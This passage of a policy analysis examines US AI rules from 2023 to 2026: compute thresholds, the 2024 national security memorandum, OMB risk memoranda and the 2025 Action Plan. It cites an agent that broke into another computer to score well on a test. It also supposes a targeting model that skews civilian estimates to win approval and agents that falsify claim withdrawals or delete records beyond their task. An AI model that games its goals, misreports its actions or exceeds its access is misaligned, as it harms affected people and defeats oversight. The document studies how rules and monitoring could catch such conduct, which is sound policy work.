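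Officials deliberately set the order's computing threshold high to catch future systems and not existing ones, according to Scharre. He cited leaked figures that put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. He estimated that computing use was doubling roughly every ten months, a rate at which a fivefold increase would take a little under two years. The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which several existing models had probably already crossed.

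Biden's order did not last long enough for the line to matter much. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still knew of no model above 10²⁶ in February 2025, a month after Trump had revoked the order. The duty to report plans and clusters may have reached some companies earlier, but no publicly known model ever crossed the general threshold while it was in force. (The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Trump's own order of June 2026.)

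### Too broad, too burdensome or too light?

Cruz's September 2024 letter is an example of the complaint that the order was too broad. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the administration of citing "amorphous" harms, as he believed it had done to justify censoring social media, and described section 4 as a plan to control speech.

Some of the order's text supports his case. Section 1 lists disinformation as a harm, the definition of red-teaming includes discriminatory outputs, and the phrase "influence real or virtual events" is vague enough to worry a critic who already distrusts the people who wrote it. But the definition that triggers the reporting duty weakens his case. Anderljung and colleagues had listed four dangerous capabilities, which were weapons, cyber attacks, evasion of control and highly persuasive disinformation. The order's definition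 includes the first three but omits disinformation.

The administration defended the order's breadth by arguing that a technology used everywhere needs a policy that covers everything. In *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, described the order's scope as running from healthcare, hiring and housing to "some national security, but not a ton". This defence answers the charge of overreach better than the question of which danger mattered most. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw merit in broad principles for a fast-moving technology but conceded that they created ambiguity.

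Cruz also thought that the order would discourage innovation and protect established companies. Commerce had addressed the point about cost two days before he wrote, in a proposed rule. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them large, and that the survey would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. A duty that falls only on the largest developers also seems unlikely to protect them from smaller rivals, at least until cheaper computing brought those rivals above the thresholds.

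The estimate is the department's own, though, and it leaves out the tests and security measures that companies might feel pressure to adopt. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the White House order as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector, which is fair for the order as a whole. Buchanan called the administration's approach "a light touch" and claimed that there had been "no AI regulation". The first description is defensible, but the second is harder to reconcile with a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act. He also argued that safety rules let a technology advance faster, as they had on the railways, but railway safety standards governed how companies ran trains, while section 4.2 only required AI developers to provide information.

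People worried about extreme risks could object that the order did too little. Scharre pointed out that it did not specify what would happen if officials judged the safety measures in a company's report inadequate. Companies did not need approval before releasing a model. Triolo and Perera (2023), in *White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI*, found the order sweeping in scope but short of concrete measures. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted safety standards, reports to regulators, and a way to make companies comply, possibly through licences. The order started work on voluntary standards and required the reports, but it did not require companies to meet the standards before releasing a model.

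Two replies have some merit. The first is that the Defense Production Act powers Commerce relied on are for gathering information, so a licensing system would have needed a different legal basis, most plausibly a new law. The second is that nobody knew in 2023 how soon the dangers would arrive. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, thought the order's work on evaluation could, if done well, give the government an "empirical and proportionate response" to future models. This is a good argument for gathering evidence first, but a weaker defense of the order once the evidence comes in, because a company could have reported that its model deceived its testers and released it the next day without breaking any rule in section 4.2.

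## How did the 2024 national security memorandum define AI safety?

Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, defined AI safety as the mechanisms by which people and organisations reduce harm from the "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior" of AI. The harm can come from a model, a larger system that contains it, or the way people use either. The 2023 order, which called for the memorandum, described dangerous models at length but never defined "AI safety".

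Malicious use comes first in that list, but the wording does not rank it above the rest. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen is using it maliciously. An analyst who relies on a translation model to judge whether a speaker is lying has misapplied it, though she means no harm. The agent that broke into another organisation's computer to get full marks on a programming test did not fail at its task, and nobody abused it. Its action fits under unintended behaviour more easily than under any of NIST's seven characteristics.

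Unintended behaviour is a wider category than misalignment. It includes a chatbot inventing a court case, which most engineers would call inaccuracy. The memorandum's definition does not mention goals, but it concerns the *potential* for harm, so it would cover a model that had learned a bad goal and not yet acted on it, if anyone could detect that goal.

The memorandum defines "AI security" separately, as the practices that protect AI systems from attack, theft and damage. Safety roughly means protecting people from AI. If a spy steals a model's weights, the developer's security has failed, but if he then uses the model to attack a power grid, the damage is a matter of safety. Under these definitions, an official who kept the word "security" and dropped "safety" would leave out both misuse and unintended behaviour.

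Biden left "trustworthiness" undefined, although it is in the memorandum's title. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024) concluded in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* that agencies therefore had leeway to set their own minimum standards. The memorandum took many other definitions from the 2023 order, so a "dual-use foundation model" could still be one that evades human control through deception. Biden also added the term "frontier AI model", meaning a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks. Unlike the order's computing threshold, this standard rises as the best models improve, and a small, cheap model would meet it by scoring well enough.

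### From the definition to the tests

Section 3.3 of the memorandum gave the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a unit of NIST that the Commerce Department renamed in 2025, a central role in the government's testing. An official quoted in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) called the memorandum the institute's "formal charter".

AISI was to be the government's main contact for AI developers. It had to build a lasting ability to test frontier models before release, with the companies' consent, for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy". The Energy Department kept the lead on nuclear risk. AISI's tests were also to address privacy, discrimination and free expression where appropriate. But AISI had no say over whether a model was fit for military or intelligence work, which the agency that wanted to use it would decide.

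As a start, AISI had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would assess whether a model could:

- help with cyber attacks
- speed up work on biological or chemical weapons
- "autonomously carry out malicious behavior"
- automate the making and release of other models "with such capabilities"

Helping and speeding up both assume a human attacker, but autonomous malicious behaviour needs one only at the start, if at all. A model might carry out a whole break-in because a criminal started it, or because the break-in served some aim of its own. "Malicious" is an odd word for the second case, since the programming agent bore nobody any ill will. An evaluator could avoid this question by testing whether the model can break in unaided, since the test is the same in both cases. As with the evasion clause of the 2023 order, the result would show whether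 the model could do it, but not whether it was inclined to.

The item about other models concerns AI that builds AI. A model that speeds up AI research would count only if it could produce models with the dangerous abilities on the list. Evaluators would struggle to make this distinction in practice, because training a dangerous general-purpose model takes much the same skills as training a harmless one. The list does not include deceiving overseers, though AISI could add other risks that it identified.

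AISI also had 180 days to write guidance for developers of dual-use foundation models, building on the guidelines that the 2023 order had requested. Biden named five topics:

- measuring abilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons and to automated cyber attacks
- societal risks, such as harassment and impersonation
- preventing "malicious or improper use"
- checking whether safeguards work
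- managing risk from before development until after release

Most of the five topics concern misuse. The last two are broad enough to include a model that acts on its own, but none mentions autonomy or unintended behaviour. The definition therefore clearly covers danger from the system itself, the tests cover it to some extent, and the advice that developers were to receive hardly covers it. This is probably partly because misuse was easier to test. An evaluator can ask a model how to make a nerve agent and mark the answer, but there was no agreed way to measure whether a model would act against its instructions.

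The classified tests also focused mainly on misuse. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to examine how far AI systems, "if misused", could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was to test models for nuclear and radiological knowledge, both as developers supplied them and after testers had modified them to perform better.

AISI had to tell a developer if it or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, but it had no power to delay a release. It also had to report to the President every year on its findings, whether a model had needed safeguards and whether these worked, and how adequate its testing methods were.

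### Research without a budget

Biden told eight agencies to "prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness": the departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Science Foundation, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. He did not name a sum or order any of them to fund a particular programme, and the memorandum's closing provisions made all of it subject to the money Congress supplied. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, complained in the speech announcing the memorandum that federal funding for non-defence research had "declined significantly" that fiscal year (Sullivan 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

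The memorandum listed interpretability among the subjects that the research "may include", alongside formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification), privacy technology and the detection of fake images. An agency could therefore have complied by working only on detecting fake images. A separate instruction required the same eight agencies to prioritise the security, robustness and reliability of AI systems, so the memorandum made a firmer commitment to robustness than to interpretability.

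### Prohibited uses and human oversight

The White House issued the memorandum with a second document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which set rules for the government's own AI systems. The memorandum mostly concerns frontier models, but CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* points out that the framework covers every kind of AI that agencies use in national security systems.

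The framework prohibited nine uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to suppress free speech unlawfully, to disadvantage someone unlawfully because of race, sex or religion, or to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone. AI could not make the final decision on an asylum claim. Other bans had exceptions. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They could use it to infer emotions from personal data if they had a lawful and justified reason, and they could circulate intelligence reports based only on AI if they warned the reader.

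The rule on nuclear weapons requires a human to stay "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using them. The word "informing" makes this stricter than a rule about launches alone, because a person must also stay involved in the work that leads up to the decision, though the rule still allows AI to be used in that work. CSIS thought it likely that US officials had raised the subject with China at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

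All nine prohibitions apply to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing, so they restrain officials. Their wording would not obviously cover a system that took over a step a person was supposed to perform if nobody had intended it to.

For "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had to follow minimum practices:

- weigh the expected benefits against the risks, and drop the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh them
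- test the system in realistic conditions
- have someone outside the development team evaluate it, where practicable
- train operators, and guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily
- make particular people accountable for decisions that relied on AI
- keep monitoring the system, and give staff a way to report unsafe behaviour

The high-impact list includes malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight in ways that risk "unintended performance or operation", spread by itself or damage infrastructure. This resembles a loss-of-control scenario, but the framework doesn't ban such software. An agency could deploy it after following the practices or getting a waiver. A chief AI officer could waive any of the practices for up to a year at a time, and had to report each waiver to the agency's head and the national security adviser within three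 days.

### Control of a weapon and control of a model's goals

Neither document did much to restrict autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the framework largely left the subject to the Pentagon's existing policy, Directive 3000.09. When a reporter on the White House call asked about a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, officials pointed to that directive and to a political declaration on military AI that around 60 countries had joined.

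Under both texts, the President decides when to order military operations, and forces use AI within a "human chain of command and control". These provisions establish who gives the orders, but they assume that the AI will carry them out as intended.

Suppose an AI system recommends targets to a commander, and during training its developer rewarded it whenever commanders approved a recommendation. It may have learned to make its recommendations look good, for instance by underestimating how many civilians are nearby. The commander still decides, a named person is accountable, and trained staff oversee the estimates, but the decision rests on distorted numbers. This is a problem with the model's goals, and a human in the loop who sees only the model's output may not notice it. Even if the system's estimates are accurate, a commander could use it for an unlawful strike, and rules on use exist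 for that case.

The framework's realistic testing and monitoring would expose the distorted estimates if someone compared them with what happened, and its training against automation bias would make staff more likely to check. As with NIST's framework, though, these methods can catch only errors that leave evidence.

### What agencies did before and after January 2025

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. The earliest deadline in section 3.3 was 120 days after signing, so all of the section's deadlines came after Trump took office.

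| Task in section 3.3 | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run classified cyber tests | NSA | February 21, 2025 |
| Ability to run nuclear and radiological tests | Energy Department | February 21, 2025 |
| Tests of at least two frontier models | AISI | April 22, 2025 |
| Guidance for developers | AISI | April 22, 2025 |
| Plan for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security, AISI | May 22, 2025 |
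| First reports to the President on test results | AISI, Energy Department | July 21, 2025 |

AISI and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024, two days before the memorandum, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The two institutes ran separate but complementary tests of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the publication in November as the first of its kind. They then tested o1, which OpenAI released on December 5, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records. On a strict reading, the Claude test may have come too early to count towards the required two, but AISI had in substance done what Biden asked by the time he left office.

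On November 20, AISI formed a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health (Department of Energy, 2024). The memorandum had directed most of these agencies to coordinate their tests with AISI, though it did not call for this taskforce by name.

The taskforce continued after the Biden administration ended, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. This supports the suggestion in Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) that some of the policy might continue, which the law firm based on Trump's first-term orders. Outsiders can't easily judge whether agencies carried out the rest of the memorandum, because the NSA's tests were classified, the yearly reports went to the President,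 and the memorandum did not require anyone to publish them. The memorandum stayed in force until June 2026, but that is only weak evidence that agencies did all the work it assigned.

Trump's NSPM-11 replaced the memorandum and its "associated guidance", which almost certainly included the framework. (Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) dates the signing to June 5, a day earlier than Klare does.) EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the new text has no list of prohibited uses, no high-impact category and no minimum practices. The public text does lack all three, but Trump also ordered a new governance policy, a classified annex and an update to the weapons directive, all within 90 days, so some of the old rules could return in another form.

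The White House defined "AI security" in NSPM-11 and left out "AI safety". Its definition of "AI incident response" covers lost data and "performance degradation", and an agent that raised its score by breaking into a computer would probably not count as degraded. But Trump also told agencies to prioritise research on steerability and controllability, whereas Biden had only allowed for interpretability research. The 2026 instruction is more direct than Biden's about shaping what a model pursues, but it offers people much less protection from the government's own use of AI.

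### Did the memorandum ask for speed and caution at once?

Biden asked agencies to act with "responsible speed", which readers could take as emphasizing either responsibility or speed. CSIS acknowledged an "apparent contradiction" between the memorandum's attention to safety and its push for faster adoption. In 2026, Small Wars Journal described the memorandum's posture as cautious governance first.

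Sullivan's answer was that safeguards would help the government adopt AI sooner. He warned that the country could have the best team but lose because it "didn't put it on the field". "Uncertainty breeds caution", he said, so officials who doubt that a system is reliable are slow to try it. An official on the White House call made a similar point about legal doubt, and CSIS added that government staff worry that unknowingly breaking a rule could damage their careers. Sullivan also used Buchanan's comparison with the railways, which fits the framework better than the reporting rules for AI companies because the framework was about how the government would run its own systems.

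The argument that safeguards speed adoption is strongest for the prohibitions, because an official can quickly check a short list of banned uses and see that a plan to sort maintenance records is not on it. The argument is weaker for the high-impact practices, since an impact assessment and an independent evaluation take time even when the rules are clear. The drafters seem to have known that safeguards can slow adoption, because they included among the grounds for a waiver that a practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

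Other critics were more concerned about enforcement. The American Civil Liberties Union said that national security agencies had been "left to police themselves", as Parrish and colleagues report. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) welcomed the memorandum as progress but called for "compulsory requirements" in place of voluntary commitments. When a reporter raised the same point on the White House call, an official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum mainly concerned the government's commitments for its own use of AI.

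Sullivan believed that safeguards would speed adoption, but Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations had slowed it. Neither offered figures. Agencies had until April 22, 2025, to begin following the framework's minimum practices. That was three months into Trump's term, when the people who shared Sullivan's view were no longer in charge.

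## What counts as AI risk in OMB guidance to agencies?

OMB writes the rules for most federal agency uses of AI outside national security, from screening job applicants to controlling dams. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, addresses risks that "result from any reliance on AI outputs" in an agency's decisions or actions. This idea of risk has little to do with how powerful a model is.

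OMB treats no system as too simple to count as AI, because a simple system can do as much harm as a complex one. If an official denies a disability claim because of a wrong score, the claimant suffers the same harm whether the score came from a frontier model or from a formula with a dozen variables. The 2023 order's general reporting duty for models, by contrast, began at 10²⁶ operations. Under OMB's approach, a small scoring formula used this way has to meet the strictest rules, while a frontier model that drafts press releases might not.

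### Two memoranda on using AI and two on buying it

Biden's OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024 and M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), which covers contracts, that September. Trump's OMB replaced both on April 3, 2025, with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which covers use, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which covers purchases. The law-review article *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn general principles into procedures that officials can follow.

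M-24-10 stayed in effect for ten weeks after Trump revoked the 2023 order. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that revoking the order did not address what agencies had already done under it. Congress had also required such guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020, so Trump's OMB could rewrite the guidance but not drop it.

The transition between contract rules was less smooth. M-24-18 gave agencies until December 1, 2024 to bring their riskier AI contracts into compliance. Its rules for other AI contracts applied only to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, eleven days before OMB withdrew them. The rules in M-25-22 applied to solicitations issued from September 30. On the face of the two texts, neither memo covered contracts that agencies advertised between the withdrawal and September 30.

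M-25-22 also requires agencies to consider risk earlier in a purchase. Before an agency studies the market, its staff must judge, as far as practicable, whether the product is likely to have high-impact uses. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell when in a purchase to assess risk.

### "Safety-impacting", "rights-impacting" and "high-impact"

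In 2024 OMB had two categories of AI that needed extra care, and in 2025 it merged them into one.

| | Safety-impacting (2024) | Rights-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the output | Produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision | Is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity | Is a principal basis for a decision or action |
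| Size of the effect | Potential to affect safety significantly | Legal, material, binding or similarly significant | Legal, material, binding or significant |
| What it affects | Life and well-being; climate and environment; critical infrastructure, including elections; strategic assets | Civil rights, liberties and privacy; equal opportunities; access to government services | Civil rights, liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, jobs and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; strategic assets |

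The merged definition still covers most of what the earlier ones did, though OMB dropped climate and the environment and no longer names elections. Each memorandum also lists uses that OMB presumes to fall in the category. The 2025 list is shorter and omits emotion detection, student monitoring and child custody recommendations, among other uses. An agency using AI for one of the omitted uses would still have to check it against the general definition.

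The bigger change is to the presumption, which in 2024 applied to any listed use in which AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. An agency that disagreed needed a documented risk assessment and a determination by its chief AI officer, the senior official responsible for its AI, who could not delegate the decision. In 2025 OMB presumes that a listed use is high-impact if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. That test is already most of the definition of high-impact AI, so the presumption now adds much less. Another official can now decide that a listed use falls outside the category, but must notify the chief AI officer in writing.

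Much therefore depends on the words "a principal basis", which OMB does not define. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis. A footnote in M-25-22 instead uses "the primary basis", which would allow only one and exempt more systems. OMB presents the footnote as repeating the definition in M-25-21, so the difference is probably a mistake, but a purchasing officer who read only M-25-22 could think the rule is narrower than it is.

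### The minimum practices side by side

Once a use is in one of these categories, the agency must follow a set of minimum practices or stop using the AI.

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test in a real-world context; do not use the AI unless results show the benefits and enough control of the risks | Test before deployment and plan how to reduce risks, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
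| Impact assessment | Cover purpose, risks and data; do not use the AI unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Cover purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights; an official signs to accept the risk |
| Independent review | By an office not directly involved in development | By a reviewer in the agency not involved in development |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review at least once a year and after major changes | Continuous, with periodic human review where feasible |
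| Human oversight | Identify actions the AI may not take without extra oversight; add a fail-safe where people cannot step in at once | Oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases"; a fail-safe when practicable |
| Discrimination | For rights-impacting AI, test for significant disparities between groups and reduce harmful ones | Describe plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination; monitor for breaches of civil rights law |
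| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not among the practices |
| Appeal | Human review for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Choosing a human instead | Required for rights-impacting AI, where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer, who reports to OMB within 30 days | The same; limited pilots are also exempt |

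The wording of the grounds for a waiver is unchanged. The chief AI officer must find that a practice would increase risks overall or, as in the 2024 national security framework, unacceptably impede critical operations. Appeals arguably became broader in 2025, because they now cover safety as well as rights. Most of the losses fall on the people affected, because agencies no longer have to tell them about an adverse AI-based decision or offer them a human alternative.

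OMB specified in both memoranda that they create no rights for the public. If an agency skipped a practice, a claimant would have to seek a remedy under other law.

### A model that ranks benefit claims

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 disability claims a year and has enough staff to decide 6,000. It buys a model that scores each claim's likelihood of success, and officers start with the highest scores. The 4,000 lowest-scoring claims go unread that year, although nobody has rejected them.

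M-24-10 listed decisions on access to government benefits among the uses of AI presumed to be rights-impacting. The ranking significantly influences who gets a benefit and when, so the agency would have had to treat the model as rights-impacting unless its chief AI officer found, based on a risk assessment, that it did not meet the definition.

Before switching the model on, staff would have had to write down what it was for and what could go wrong, test it in conditions close to real use, and get a review from people who had not built it. They would also have had to compare its accuracy across groups, check whether something like a postcode was standing in for race, and consult claimants. Once the model was running, the agency would have had to review it every year and train officers to resist automation bias. The agency would have owed a notice to any claimant turned down because of a score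 and, where practicable, an appeal to a human and a way to opt out of the model. It is less clear whether it would have owed a notice to the 4,000 people still waiting, since a delay may not count as an "adverse decision or action".

Under M-25-21, the agency must first ask whether the score is a principal basis for a decision. The best guide to how officials answer this comes from August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, applied the phrase to software that screens job applicants. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally considers such a use not high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. If officials merely sign off on the software's output, the use is high-impact.

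OPM's memo does not bind an agency that pays benefits, but its reasoning also applies to the claims that officers open. An officer is relying mainly on the score if she glances at a 12 and clicks "deny", but not if she reads the medical file and reaches her own view.

This reasoning doesn't apply well to the 4,000 claims that nobody opens, because they are waiting only because of their score. OMB's account of risk, which is nearly the same in both memoranda, includes cases where it is not apparent that a decision took place, such as when an AI system "silently declines to take an action". The better reading is therefore that the ranking is high-impact even if every officer is conscientious. An agency could still argue that putting claims in order decides nothing, and that argument is easier to make under the 2025 text than under the 2024 text.

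If the agency accepts that the model is high-impact, it must test the model, assess its effects and costs, have someone in the agency but outside the project review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk. It must then monitor the model, train the officers, provide for appeals and take feedback from the public where appropriate. Claimants can appeal a denial, but they may not know there was a score to challenge, because the agency does not have to tell them about the model. The agency also does not have to compare accuracy across groups as a separate exercise, although it would be hard to monitor for unlawful discrimination without doing so.

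The agency could also begin with a pilot, say in one region for six months. If its chief AI officer certified the pilot, the agency would have to follow the minimum practices only where practicable. Where possible, it would also have to let claimants choose whether to take part.

### Would either regime catch an agent that ignores its instructions?

Now suppose the agency replaces the ranking model with an agent and tells it to reduce the backlog. The agent finds that closing incomplete claims is the quickest way, so it closes 3,000 and records them as withdrawn. It gave no advice for an official to rely on.

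Both memoranda still cover the agent. They use the definition of AI from a 2019 defence act, which includes software agents that achieve goals by planning and acting, and OMB adds that fully autonomous systems count. Unlike the definition in the 2023 order, this one doesn't mention "human-defined objectives". Closing a claim affects someone's access to benefits, and OMB's account of risk includes actions that AI fully automates, so the agency should have applied the minimum practices before the agent handled any files.

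Those practices might well have prevented the damage. M-24-10 would have required the agency to identify the actions that the agent could not take without extra human oversight, and closing claims is an obvious candidate. M-25-21 requires monitoring to be designed to detect "unforeseen circumstances", and calling a sample of the claimants who had supposedly withdrawn would have exposed the false records.

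OMB's guidance is harder to apply to an agent that is bought for a harmless task but acts outside its instructions. Officials assess a *use* of AI, which in practice means what they intend or expect the system to do. M-24-10 applied its presumptions to AI "used or expected to be used" for a listed purpose. In M-25-21, OMB reminds agencies that their precautions should be proportionate to the risk anticipated from the "intended use". Suppose an agent bought to tidy shared folders gets into the claims database while looking for duplicates and deletes records there. Acting outside instructions is not an intended use, so the agent would have fallen outside the strict rules until it did the damage. The agency could then reclassify it.

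Ordinary computer security would be a better defence here. Both memoranda leave existing cybersecurity policy in place, and an agent is less likely to delete data from the claims database if it doesn't have the password.

The 2024 wording suited AI agents slightly better because safety-impacting AI included systems whose output "produces an action". OMB dropped those words in 2025, perhaps without meaning anything by it, since the definition of rights-impacting AI had never contained them. An agent's output can still be "a principal basis" for its own action, but that phrase is an awkward fit for a system that acts without anyone consulting it.

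Under M-24-10, agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices when they used AI only to evaluate a possible purchase or to test it in controlled conditions. The exemption for controlled testing did not extend to real-world use. OMB did not write rules for an agent that leaves its test environment, which turns a controlled test into real-world use without any official having allowed it. The agent that broke into another organisation's computer during a programming test would have raised this problem.

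A few parts of OMB's guidance came closer to addressing the model itself. M-24-10 encouraged agencies buying generative AI, especially dual-use foundation models, to ask for the results of red-teaming against "deceptive outputs", among other faults. This was only a recommendation, and "deceptive" could simply mean misleading. The purchasing advice in M-25-21 omits this recommendation. M-25-22 does require purchasing teams to identify risks to the nine principles in Trump's 2020 order, including the one on deactivating AI. M-26-04, OMB's later memorandum on unbiased AI, covers the slant of a model's answers rather than its behaviour as an agent.

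### From "risk management" to "public trust"

The titles of OMB's 2024 and 2025 memoranda on AI use both include "governance" and "innovation". In the 2025 title, OMB replaced the third term, "risk management", with "public trust", listed innovation first among the three, and added "Accelerating" as the opening word.

The text of the memoranda partly reflects their titles. In 2024 OMB wanted agencies to "seize the opportunities AI presents while managing its risks". In 2025 it wanted a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and told agencies to keep the requirements in their risk policies to the minimum necessary. Chief AI officers were already responsible for promoting AI and managing its risks, and now also "champion" their agency's AI goals. When the White House (2025) announced the new memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary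 bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing processes for a widening gap in adoption.

The contrast is weaker on purchasing. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) lists managing risk and competition among vendors as aims, and M-25-22 has the same two aims.

"Public trust" is a looser goal than risk management, because people can trust a bad system or distrust a good one. But OMB listed its "minimum risk management practices" under public trust, so agencies still have to do most of the same work. Brookings sees the new memoranda as a continuation of the earlier ones. FAS finds similar elements in both versions but calls the newer approach "more flexible" and "agency-driven". FAS's description fits the details better, because the lists of practices are much alike but the looser presumption gives an agency more freedom to decide that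 the list doesn't apply.

### What agencies had done by 2026

Agencies had to follow the 2024 practices by December 1, 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office. OMB replaced them four months later and gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document their use of the new minimum practices and shut down any high-impact AI that did not comply. Agencies must give this documentation to OMB but do not have to publish it. The public can read the yearly inventories of AI uses that most agencies publish, and summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact.

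Accounts differ on how broadly agencies apply the high-impact label. Federal News Network's *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (2026) reports that Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, thought agencies had been "overly cautious" and too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Gabe Menchaca, who worked at OMB under Biden, agreed that agencies are "super risk-averse" and tend to wait for OPM's permission. By contrast, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) cites an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who found that agencies' latest inventories often treat AI as not high-impact when it does not itself make the decision.

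Both could be right, since Starr was talking about hiring and the inventories cover everything. Starr also had a reason to want looser classification, because OPM was about to add AI features to its own hiring platforms. The analyst's observation is more worrying. OMB's test is whether a decision rests on the output, and under M-25-21 a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency that exempts a system simply because a person makes the final decision has misread the rule.

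Such mistakes matter more because so many people use these tools. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that AI tools had more than 3.4 million users across the government in May 2026. Much of this use will be trivial, and the National Archives has decided that AI used for "personal convenience" need not create official records.

For the rest, classification often depends on whether an official actually reads the file. OPM's distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. An officer who has to clear 60 claims in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and if the score is usually right, she has good reason to stop reading the files. In 2024 OMB required agencies to train staff to guard against automation bias. The 2025 memorandum still requires training in how to interpret and act on an AI system's output, but it no longer names automation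 bias.

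## What does the 2025 AI Action Plan mean by interpretability, control and robustness?

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on January 23, 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's 2023 order. The new order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The words "safe" and "trustworthy" appear only in the cited title of Biden's order.

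Trump told three White House officials to review every policy, rule and other action that agencies had taken under the 2023 order, and to identify any that might conflict with the new policy or "present obstacles" to it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. The reviewers had to consider whether an action got in the way of dominance, but not what harm it prevented, so a safety measure that slowed nobody down could stay in place. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on agency AI to match the new policy, and took 70.

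The same three officials had 180 days to write an action plan. Michael Kratsios (the President's science adviser), David Sacks (his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (his national security adviser) signed it. The White House published the plan on July 23, one day after it was due to the President.

### Why the plan asks for this research

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has 30 items, one of which is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The item consists of a five-sentence paragraph and three recommended actions.

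According to the plan, engineers understand in general how large language models work but often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. This can make a system hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defence, national security or other work "where lives are at stake". Breakthroughs on these problems would let the United States make fuller use of AI in "high-stakes national security domains".

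Prediction depends less on explanation than this suggests. Suppose a company runs its programming agent through the same test 1,000 times, and the agent breaks into another organisation's computer in 30 of those runs. The company can predict roughly how often this will happen in the next 1,000 runs without knowing why. That prediction is much less useful once the agent gets a different task or network. Someone who knows that the agent treats every machine it can reach as part of the test could work out what it will do there. Soldiers often face conditions that nobody has tested, so the plan's case for interpretability is fairly good.

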